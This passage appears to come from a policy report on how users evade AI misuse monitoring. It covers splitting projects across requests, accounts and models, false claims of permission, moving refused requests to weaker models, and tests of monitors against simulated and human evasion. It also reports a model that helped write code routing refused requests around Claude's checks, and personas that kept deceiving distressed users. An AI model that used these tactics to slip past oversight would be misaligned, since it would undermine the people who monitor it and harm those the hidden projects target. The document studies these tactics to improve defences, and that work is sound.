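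If the people with the most to hide are the most likely to remove a mark, many of the remaining marks will be on outputs from people who followed the rules. Similarly, Pangram flagged polished abstracts far more often than disguised ones.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many real users remove watermarks or provenance metadata. GitHub stars and search trends show interest, but they may include people who never removed anything and miss people who reworded their texts by hand. OpenAI's figures show what happens when a certain share of words changes, not how many words users typically change. Testing texts found online wouldn't settle the question, because a missing mark doesn't show that anyone removed it.

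## How do users split work across requests, accounts and models?

Users can hide what a project is for by splitting it across separate requests, several accounts or models from different companies, so that nobody who checks their AI use sees enough of it to object. Someone setting up a fake law firm might ask a chatbot for website text, a translated letter and a polite payment reminder. Each request looks like ordinary office work. Rewording an essay or removing a watermark, by contrast, hides where a text came from.

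Task splitting means dividing a project into requests that each look harmless on their own. It works because each request gives only weak evidence of misuse, which adds up only if someone combines it. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and fraudsters are twice as likely as other users to make each of 20 requests. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to a fraudster to about 1 in 5,000, which is far too low to act on. If all 20 come from one account and each is independent evidence, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favor of fraud. If the fraudster divides them evenly among four accounts, the chance for each account is only about 1 in 300.

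The assumption of independence makes monitoring look easier than it is. A real law firm also needs a website, letters and payment reminders, so an innocent user who makes the first few requests will probably make the rest. After reading all 20 requests, the AI company may know only that someone is running a law firm. Combining the requests helps only if the harmful project as a whole looks different from an innocent one.

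### Dividing a project into requests

Some of the best evidence on splitting comes from hackers' own computers. *Keep going bro you've got this*, a study by Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on the machines where they run. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Such logs can show a user's whole project, including parts kept in separate conversations.

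Talos found that hackers got past the models' safeguards by spreading risky work over several sessions and files. Axios reports that some started a new session in the middle of a task. But the researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Most of the time, a hacker falsely claimed to have permission for the work and the model complied, so there was little reason to spend time on an elaborate disguise.

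One attack toolkit divided each operation among 15 written procedures and more than a dozen AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. It gave no agent the overall aim. Cisco Talos explains that safeguards check each request separately, so a small, innocent-looking fragment rarely triggers them. The toolkit's operators broke into several organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

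Talos calls this division the toolkit's core evasion technique. However, it also allowed the toolkit to run without supervision, and developers of lawful software divide work among agents in much the same way. The operators also reportedly avoided openly aggressive terms in the agents' instructions. This is better evidence of intent to evade, because avoiding those terms would do little to make the agents work better.

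Even within a single conversation, the purpose of a request can become clear only after the model has fulfilled it. Talos describes a user with little programming knowledge who asked for a tool that floods a network with traffic, supposedly to test the defenses of a home network. The user mentioned Android televisions only after the model had built the tool, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them already. The model then objected repeatedly, but the user already had the basic tool.

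### A fraud that no single chat reveals

Sometimes the fact that would reveal misuse never appears in the conversation with the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages and matches.

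About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude couldn't, such as make live video calls. A different company's model suggested replies for these workers to send. The table shows how little of the operation each party could see.

| Who could have noticed | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The personas' conversations, and work on building the apps |
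| Provider of a smaller model | Suggested replies for the paid workers, and checks of photos and voices |
| Provider of an image model | Profile pictures |
| Apple and Google | Apps that behaved differently while the stores were reviewing them |
| A user | One match at a time, with no way to tell which were AI |

Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, an average of at most 94 per person. Anthropic says that Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and that neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any exchange.

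The conversations did contain some signs of the deception. The studio's instructions told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, some with users who were seriously ill or in acute distress, the model's reasoning also mentioned the harm, although its replies stayed in character. Still, a companion service could give similar instructions for customers who know they are talking to an AI and enjoy the illusion. A reviewer could tell the two services apart only by knowing what the studio had told its customers, which was in its advertising.

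This limits what checking the chats can achieve. The company could recognize the fraudster in the earlier example by looking at all 20 requests together. But a reviewer who read all 2.36 million dating messages might still think they came from a popular companion app.

The parts of the operation also had different purposes. Many honest apps use one model for conversation and another for pictures as ordinary specialization, but specialization doesn't explain making an app behave differently during a store's review.

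### Spreading traffic over thousands of accounts

The largest known examples of splitting across accounts come from a dispute between AI companies over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to distill Claude without permission and doesn't offer Claude in China. A Chinese company that wants to distill Claude therefore needs accounts that hide who is using them.

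Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, they quickly moved their traffic to the second.

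Anthropic had made a similar accusation in June. It counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, in a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added.

Anthropic also accuses other Chinese AI developers, including Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu, and gives enough figures to estimate how heavily they used each account. The last column of the table assumes that every account was active for the whole period. If the developers rotated accounts, they used the active ones more heavily than the column shows.

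| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Zhipu, one set of requests | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

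A person who uses a chatbot at work can easily send six or 13 requests a day, so the volume on one of those accounts would not look suspicious. An account that sends 860 a day looks automated, but many paying customers connect software to Claude. A limit strict enough to catch the first two campaigns would also stop many ordinary users.

According to Anthropic, the Alibaba operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. An unusual instruction from one account means little, but thousands of accounts using the same one are probably connected. Spreading the traffic across accounts hid its volume but not the shared instruction, so the content of the requests may have been more revealing than their number.

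Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This traffic would have been harder to recognize because real people had written the requests for their own purposes, so they looked like ordinary use. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, unknowingly exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic this way.

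Alibaba does not appear to have publicly answered the accusation. It did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it did not in September either. It also had not replied to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, who defended Alibaba by arguing that AI companies everywhere use distillation and that the accusation was meant to hold back China's technology. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic's September report also names in its section on distillation.

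China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a related accusation against Moonshot in a press release, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. But how common distillation is doesn't help establish who was behind the accounts.

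The public evidence for these attributions comes from Anthropic alone. The company says it has high confidence in them, but only it holds the account records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because all three used the same middlemen. The evidence that somebody ran thousands of linked accounts is therefore stronger than the evidence about which company ordered which requests.

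One account can also hide several people. While investigating biological research, Anthropic found an account belonging to a proxy reseller, a business that passes its customers' requests to an AI service through its own accounts. More than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through this account in a matter of days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Judging the account by its accumulated activity would have treated all these customers as one person.

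### Two accounts in Tumbler Ridge

The attacker in Tumbler Ridge used two known ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI banned the first in June 2025 and discovered the second after the attack. In a letter to the Canadian government dated February 26, 2026, O'Leary wrote that the company reported the second account to the police as soon as it found it.

The letter mentions the second account in a passage about people who return after a ban, which suggests that the attacker opened it to get around the ban. But the letter doesn't state when or why the attacker opened the account. Many people have a private account and another for work or school, and the attacker may already have had both in June 2025. The letter also doesn't describe the second account's contents, so readers can't tell whether finding the account earlier would have given OpenAI grounds to alert the police.

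OpenAI has promised to strengthen its system for recognizing banned users who return, focus on the highest-risk users, and regularly review how sensitive its automated detection should be.

### Using several companies' models

Linking a user's accounts within one company doesn't reveal the work they do with another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) warns that the people the company investigates may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. It describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister.

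The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models run on the organization's own computers. OpenAI had seen only the rejected plan and some of the paperwork, and it learned about the rest because the user came back for routine editing.

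Status reports are not entirely reliable evidence, since people writing for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI searched the public internet and found activity consistent with some of the tactics the user described. This supports the user's description in general, but doesn't establish how many people or accounts were involved.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu split a distillation project between two companies' models. Its researchers had another American company's leading model solve cybersecurity exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. The other company would have seen the solving and Anthropic saw the grading, either of which could be part of an honest test of a model's abilities.

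The clearest evidence of deliberate splitting comes from a platform for life scientists that served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer used another company's model for the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic would then see mostly the parts of a project it didn't object to. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

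This doesn't make the researchers dangerous. They were paying customers who disliked having their work interrupted, and a safeguard that blocks some legitimate biology will annoy the people doing it. The developer clearly meant to avoid Anthropic's checks, but much of the traffic may have been ordinary science. Some of it was more worrying, including the grant application that started the investigation. The application was linked to a military research institute and proposed work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity.

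A project can also move from one model to another as it matures. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so when Anthropic banned the subscriber, Claude's part in the design work ended but the platform already in use was unaffected. The change of model may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's monitoring, since an intelligence service would probably want to keep such data on its own machines anyway.

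### Evasion or ordinary project work?

Nearly everyone who uses AI for a large project splits up the work. Programmers use separate files and sessions, companies give staff their own accounts, and people often use one model for text and another for pictures because each is better at its task. One hacker in the logs that Cisco Talos studied wanted four AI workers, one each for problem solving, research, development and writing. An honest software team might divide its work the same way.

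Innocent users can also produce records that look suspicious. Talos describes an apparently genuine security researcher who worked through a company's systems in stages and collected more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence and draft report. The company had invited such tests and offered rewards for them, but without that invitation the same log would look like a carefully organized attack.

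The number of parts a user splits work into is therefore weak evidence of evasion, and how the user reacts after a monitor intervenes is more informative. An operator who moves all traffic to spare accounts right after a ban, or who sends only the refused requests elsewhere, is responding to the monitor. So is a hacker who opens a new session because the last one ended in a refusal, though a professional tester with a client's permission might also open a new session after a mistaken refusal.

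Sometimes even the full record doesn't show whether the work was authorized. Talos examined 64 sessions by a Portuguese-speaking user who tested Brazilian shopping and health care sites. The user kept test spreadsheets and had a report attributed to a security company, which suggests paid consulting. But the user also had the AI try about 1.9 million passwords against a site's login. The researchers did not settle whether the user had permission, even though they could read far more of the project than a classifier that sees one request.

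Some offenders make no effort to hide. OpenAI banned a group of accounts behind a romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. Some of the scam's workers told ChatGPT their occupation was "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. The operation also used ChatGPT for daily reports that listed how much it hoped to take from each victim in a final payment. It had several accounts and separate access for an automated chatbot, but this seems to reflect its division into departments for finding victims, receiving them and supervising staff.

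### Who ends up in the misuse reports

None of these sources gives the share of users who split their work to avoid detection. The AI companies can describe only the operations they found, and they choose which of those to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases are the most notable and novel it has identified rather than typical misuse.

These two kinds of selection can bias the published share in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people misuse an AI service and 200 of them split their work. If the company catches half of those who don't split and 5% of those who do, it finds 400 people who don't split and 10 who do. Only about 2% of the cases it knows of involve splitting, although the true share is 20%. If it then publishes the ten most interesting cases and five of them involve splitting, the published share will be 50%. A published share could therefore be far too high or far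 too low, and people outside the company couldn't tell which.

The Talos logs have a different bias. The AI companies didn't choose these cases, so the logs may include people no company had caught. But everyone in them had left private files open to strangers. People that careless may be less likely to use sophisticated evasion, and more careful people would leave fewer logs to find. The absence of sophisticated evasion in these logs is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

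The scale of the damage is also uncertain. OpenAI's information about the romance scam came mainly from what the scammers typed. It suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. For the dating apps, the figure of 25,000 people covers those who had conversations and does not measure how many of them paid or would have left if they had known.

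A systematic search gives a fairer sample than a collection of notable cases. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also serve military or other harmful purposes. The search covered only activity that Anthropic had already connected to such institutions, so it would have missed anyone who had hidden that connection. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the 35 efforts split work across accounts or models.

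## Where does AI use go when one channel is watched closely?

People who leave a closely watched channel can turn to chats that aren't saved, closed groups, another company's AI service or a model on their own computer. Monitoring would be pointless if it only moved the problem to these places. People often say that crime prevention only moves crime elsewhere, and criminologists have tested that claim.

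### How often does crime move?

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens. Together, the evaluations checked 572 times whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or type of offense. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, evaluators found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", meaning that crime also fell where the project had not intervened.

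These percentages count checks, not crimes, so they don't mean that a quarter of the crime moved. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare amounts. When crime moved to other places, the increase there was smaller on average than the reduction the project achieved. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reached a similar conclusion about policing aimed at particular areas.

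Evaluators can miss displacement, though, because offenders may move to a jurisdiction that doesn't share its data or switch to a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Almost half of the 572 checks tested only whether crime had moved to another place. Only 49 tested for a change of method, the closest equivalent to disguising an AI-written essay, and 11 of those found one.

Whether offenders move depends on how motivated they are, how well they know the alternatives and how close the next opportunity is. If the local supermarket installs cameras, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one, but somebody who steals for a living might. After police and the authorities disrupted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the work, which they had started only because it was easy money.

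AI use probably moves more easily than street crime. People can open another chatbot in a new browser tab, and it works much like the last one, so switching takes little knowledge or effort. The 26% figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI, but the research does show that displacement should be measured rather than assumed.

### What disappears in a temporary chat?

The easiest move is to switch the same chatbot to a mode that doesn't save the conversation to the user's history. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat also creates no memories and isn't used to improve the company's models. This hides the chat from a partner or colleague who later opens the same account. But OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, so the mode does little to hide the chat from the company.

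Employees may gain even less from using temporary chats on a work account, because they lose their own record of the conversation while their employer may still be able to retrieve it. Eligible customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, can retrieve their staff's temporary chats for 30 days, even if they have set a different storage period for other conversations.

Anthropic similarly deletes Claude's incognito chats on work accounts within 30 days, unless its systems flag them as violations. It keeps flagged chats for longer.

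Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (May 2026) describes Incognito Chat, a mode in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. The mode processes messages in a secure environment that, according to Meta, the company itself can't see into. Meta doesn't save the conversations, and by default the messages disappear for the user too. If the design works as described, automated safeguards inside that environment could still refuse a request, but no reviewer could read the conversation afterwards or connect it with other conversations.

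The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from similar systems, and that no court has yet tested whether Incognito Chat can resist a subpoena. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people choose these modes, or how many do so to avoid monitoring.

### The court order that kept deleted chats

A court can order a company to keep conversations it has promised to delete. In May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that Wang wanted to find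 out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with most API customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored no chats for zero-retention customers, so it had none to preserve. Someone covered by the order who deleted a chat in June 2025 would normally have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep a copy in a separate legal archive.

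OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The company kept some data from the preceding months, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and said only a small legal and security team could access it. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, including evidence in ChatGPT logs.

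Wang's question matters for anyone who monitors AI use through stored conversations, because if people who break rules delete more of their chats than others do, the remaining chats make rule-breaking look rarer than it is. Comparing deleted and saved chats could reveal that bias, but it wouldn't show why people deleted chats. Someone who used ChatGPT to read a newspaper without paying may have deleted the chat to hide it, or may delete every chat at the end of the day.

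### AI images in closed groups

Users can also share AI outputs where outsiders can't see them, such as in a closed group on a messaging app, although any member can copy what is shared and pass it on. Disappearing messages can be copied too. AI Forensics' *Harassment As Infrastructure*, a 2026 study of abuse on the messaging app Telegram, found members discussing Snapchat pictures that somebody had captured before they vanished.

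In South Korea in 2024, people used AI to turn photographs of women they knew into sexual images and shared them on Telegram, some in chat rooms with thousands of participants. NPR reported that the scale of the abuse was unclear because many rooms required an invitation, and that some rooms had reportedly shut down after activists and journalists began tracking them. Outsiders can't tell from a shutdown whether the members stopped or opened another room.

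Researchers at AI Forensics joined 16 groups and channels in Italy and Spain that shared intimate images without consent, and collected almost 2.8 million messages over six weeks. In the large Italian groups, members shared less material in the main chat than earlier research had found, and often invited one another to continue "in private". The researchers suggest that members moved their exchanges to private messages after press scandals and police action in Italy.

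That is plausible, but the study had no access to the private messages, and the earlier research may have covered groups with different habits. The word "private" appeared about 21,000 times, but it had several meanings, and members of the Italian groups often reposted the same message. The data can't show how much sharing moved and how much stopped.

Moving into private messages also deprives the group of images. Most of the Spanish groups in the study relied on a steady supply of images in the shared chat to keep going, so they forbade private exchanges and threatened to expel members who tried them. An expelled member would have lost access to everyone else's images.

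The evidence on AI images is limited. AI Forensics didn't download any pictures, for ethical reasons, so it couldn't count how many were AI-generated. The word "deepfake" appeared only 170 times, and the Italian and Spanish words for "undress" 777 times. These counts probably miss many AI-generated images, since members also advertised bots that produce them and people who post fakes don't need to label them. The counts therefore can't be used to estimate how much AI-generated abuse circulates in closed groups.

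Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* describes two weeks of research in June 2026 on Telegram accounts that sell fake nude images. Many had numbered names, which suggests that operators had replaced one account after another, although an operator could also run several at once. The bot that customers see is often only an interface. The customer list, payment system and image generator can be hosted elsewhere, so the operator loses little when the bot is removed. In the Italian and Spanish study, several groups that Telegram had closed reopened under the same names within hours.

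Jarvis also found that bots attract new users with free credits, which turn curiosity into a habit. If the crime research applies here, these casual users are the most likely to give up if the bots become harder to find, while the operators, who earn money from the bots, are the most likely to return.

### Moving to a model with weaker safeguards

Three cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show that users who move to a different AI model can lose anywhere from very little to most of the value. All three rely on Anthropic's own account of its investigations.

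The research platform that sent sensitive biology requests to another company's more permissive model lost very little by doing so. It reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic had no stored conversations to review. Anthropic learned of the platform in May 2026 through the platform's developers, who also used ordinary accounts, and through a grant application that a classifier had blocked. It banned all the accounts it could connect to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the platform's location.

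The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Claude's refusals kept it out of the most sensitive work, but the work continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's written results. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the researchers gave up, or how much worse the other models' answers were.

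A second researcher, working on a different and equally sensitive project, moved to weaker models from the same company. Over several weeks, this person exchanged thousands of messages with Claude from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Safeguards on the stronger models blocked this kind of research, so all the exchanges used models from Anthropic's weakest class, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5.

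Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have given. This looks like the best outcome for monitoring, because the researcher stayed where Anthropic could see the work and received less help. But Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and it couldn't compare the project with what the researcher would have achieved using a stronger model. It also can't rule out that the researcher took the harder questions to another company.

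The Chinese AI developer Zhipu tried to use Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to train its own model in cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up on Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought these had weaker safeguards.

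In this case, the safeguards stopped one use of one model but not the project. How much Zhipu lost depends mainly on the other company's model. If that model was nearly as good at cybersecurity as Fable, Zhipu lost little more than time. A company that protects its model well can therefore push determined users toward whichever strong model has the weakest protection, and it can't control how weak that protection is. Anthropic shared information about some of its cases with other AI companies, which makes switching models harder only if those companies act on it.

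### Models that nobody else can watch

No company monitors an open-weight model running on a private computer, so the user doesn't have to fear a ban, a reviewer or a court order to the AI company. But they have to set the model up and pay for the hardware, and the models small enough for an ordinary laptop are weaker than the best open-weight ones.

Nobody can count how much people use privately run models, because that use isn't monitored. Download counts don't show what the models are used for, and most people who run one privately have ordinary reasons, such as cost, curiosity or confidential data. The misuse reports contain only limited evidence. Anthropic banned one Chinese military researcher for using Claude to build software that plans attacks on air defenses. The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and had connected the software to it. The use of both at once suggests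 that the private model couldn't yet replace Claude for all the work, but the researcher still had a working alternative after the ban.

For some kinds of misuse, a private model is already good enough. Jarvis examined public code for a bot that makes fake nude images and concluded that someone could build a version on their own computer with little technical difficulty. Blocking requests for such images on the major chatbots still hinders people who would act on impulse, but people willing to look elsewhere can still make them.

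### AI use that employers don't see

Employees can avoid an employer's monitoring by using a personal account on a personal phone. The AI company can still see the conversation, but the employer can't, and any confidential document the employee pastes into it has left the employer's control. The employee may give up a better model that the employer pays for or a connection to the employer's files.

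Concealed use seems to be common. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and more than half of the employees who used AI at work admitted hiding it or passing off its output as their own. People also hide AI use where nobody monitors it, for example because they worry about their reputation, as Almog's freelancers did, so this figure doesn't show how much use monitoring displaces. To measure that, researchers would have to compare private use before and after an employer introduces monitoring.

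Staff at US financial firms have moved business conversations to personal devices even though the firms are required to keep records of them. In September 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that 16 firms would pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties because their staff, including senior managers, had routinely discussed business in text messages on personal devices. The firms had official channels that kept the required records, but texting was quicker and clients texted too.

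The bankers' case differs from AI use in two ways. A text message has a recipient, whose phone holds another copy, so an investigator who obtains one banker's phone can discover what several others wrote. A private conversation with a chatbot involves no second person who might keep or report it. The regulator could also punish the firms for missing records, which gave the firms a strong reason to look for them. Most employers face no such penalty when an employee drafts a memo with an unapproved chatbot, and if the memo is good, they may prefer not to ask how it was written.

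### When a worse tool is still an improvement

Suppose monitoring completely stops a harmful use of one AI service. A fraction m of the users move to another tool, which gives them a fraction q of the help they had before, and the rest stop. If harm is proportional to help and all the users are equally harmful, total harm falls by a fraction 1 − mq. The table shows this reduction for different values of m and q.

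| Users who move | Other tool gives 50% of the help | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 76% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 52% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

Monitoring leaves harm unchanged here only if everyone moves to the other tool and that tool is just as good. Harm can rise if the other tool helps with requests that the old one would have refused, since q is then above 100%. If everyone moves and q is 120%, harm rises by a fifth.

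The most harmful users are likely to be the most motivated to move to another tool. If 10 users out of 100 cause 60% of the harm, and those 10 move to an equally good tool while the other 90 stop, the number of users falls by 90% but the harm falls by only 40%. The company they left can also no longer notice a threat from them and warn somebody, and the formula doesn't include that loss.

The harm people do with an AI tool isn't always proportional to the tool's quality. A slightly less realistic fake nude image can humiliate its victim just as much, so a tool with 80% of the quality may do all of the damage. But if a difficult scientific or hacking project depends on one step that only the strongest models can manage, a slightly weaker model may be useless for it, and a user who switches to that model may do little more harm than one who stops.

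Monitoring reduces harm less as open-weight models improve. If 60% of users move to private models, and the help they get there rises from 50% to 80% of what they had before, the reduction in harm drops from 70% to 52%. This matters most for tasks that don't get harder, such as writing a convincing scam email, because private models eventually do them as well as anyone needs. For the most demanding tasks, monitored models may keep their lead because they are improving too.

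If the best open-weight models stay less than a year behind the leading closed ones, as they were in late 2025, restricting a dangerous new ability to well-monitored services delays its spread by less than a year. The delay is useful if software companies use it to fix flaws attackers would have exploited, but it doesn't help victims of sexual deepfakes, because people can already make those on their own computers.

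## Which designs work for AI companies when users adapt?

An AI company can't hide its monitoring for long from the people with the most reason to study it. A design is worth having if it still works once they know about it, or if defeating it takes them a lot of time or money or gives them much worse results. Filters that judge one request at a time do badly by this standard, because users can easily split a project into harmless-looking requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard filter had an AUROC of 0.60 when distinguishing pieces of dangerous biology questions from pieces of acceptable ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Retraining the filter on examples of such pieces raised this only to 0.76.

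### Adding up weak evidence

Account-level monitoring can combine weak evidence from across an account's activity, as in the earlier example of a fraudster's 20 requests. If only one user in 100,000 is a misuser, but misusers are still twice as likely as other users to send each request, the 20 requests multiply the odds that the account belongs to a misuser by 2²⁰, or about a million. Those odds are then about 10 to 1.

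If the misuser spreads the requests over ten accounts, each account makes only two. The odds that a given account is being misused then rise by a factor of 4, to about 1 in 25,000, and nobody would investigate it. But if the company discovers that the accounts belong together, it can multiply the ten factors of 4 and get back to odds of 10 to 1.

This calculation treats the requests as independent evidence, but a real law firm and a fake one need many of the same things. If the 20 requests provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, they multiply the odds of misuse by about 1,000, and the account is still about 100 times more likely to belong to an innocent user.

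A service with 700 million users would have 7,000 misusers. If they all make the 20 requests, and the company suspends everyone who makes them, it would wrongly suspend about 670 users by the first calculation and more than 680,000 by the second.

Misusers can also spread their requests over time. If the company stores conversations for 30 days and the misuser makes one of the 20 requests each week, the company never has more than five of them at once. Together, those five multiply the odds by 32. At that pace, the project takes more than four months, which may be too long for a scammer but acceptable to a government. A company could counter this tactic by keeping a running score for each account after it deletes the text.

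### Monitors with a memory

Researchers have tested several ways to include a user's earlier requests in monitoring. In the experiment on biology questions, Brown and colleagues kept a list of each user's most suspicious requests and gave it to a language model along with each new request from that user.

Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor in 2025, which rereads the conversation after each message and judges whether the requests add up to something harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this approach on 582 harmful tasks from Yueh-Han and colleagues' collection, each split into innocent-looking steps, and 583 harmless tasks.

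Two other tests covered misuse that no single conversation reveals. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a monitor the 50 most suspicious fragments from many sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the group's requests together.

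| Test | What the monitor remembered | Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025, smaller model | The user's most suspicious requests | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025, larger model | The user's most suspicious requests | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Pramod and colleagues | The conversation so far | Recall | 78% | 96% |
| Azarafrooz | Fragments from many sessions | Recall | 54% | 73% |
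| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Similar requests from other accounts | Recall | 55% | 66% |

Memory helped in every test, but the false positive rates behind these figures are high. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with a 10% false positive rate and 96% recall would catch 96 of the 100 harmful conversations in every million, but it would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

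Pramod and colleagues' sequential monitor also tended to flag conversations too early, often while the user was still making harmless preparations. Its first flag came between the model's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% of harmful conversations, and even the best monitor managed only 50%. A company that blocks people that early will also stop some who would never have gone further. Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the monitors resist deliberate evasion.

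Azarafrooz tested monitors against simulated adaptation. A language model rewrote suspicious sessions until a monitor that judged one session at a time stopped flagging them, or six attempts had failed. That monitor caught all 26 attacks before the rewriting and 14 afterwards. After the rewriting, a monitor that read the complete record of every session caught 13, and the monitor with 50 fragments caught 19. The monitor with 50 fragments also wrongly flagged the fewest of the 14 difficult innocent cases. It flagged three, compared with nine for the monitor that judged one session at a time.

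However, the rewriting targeted only the monitor without memory. Someone who knew about the 50 fragments would try to keep revealing ones out of that set, so 73% is probably too high for an informed attacker. The figure is also rough because it is based on 26 attacks.

In a harder test, six people spent two months attacking the monitor that groups requests across accounts, and they could see how it grouped and scored their requests. They found that rewording requests could scatter an attack over several groups and delay its review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems, but say that it still doesn't solve distributed misuse.

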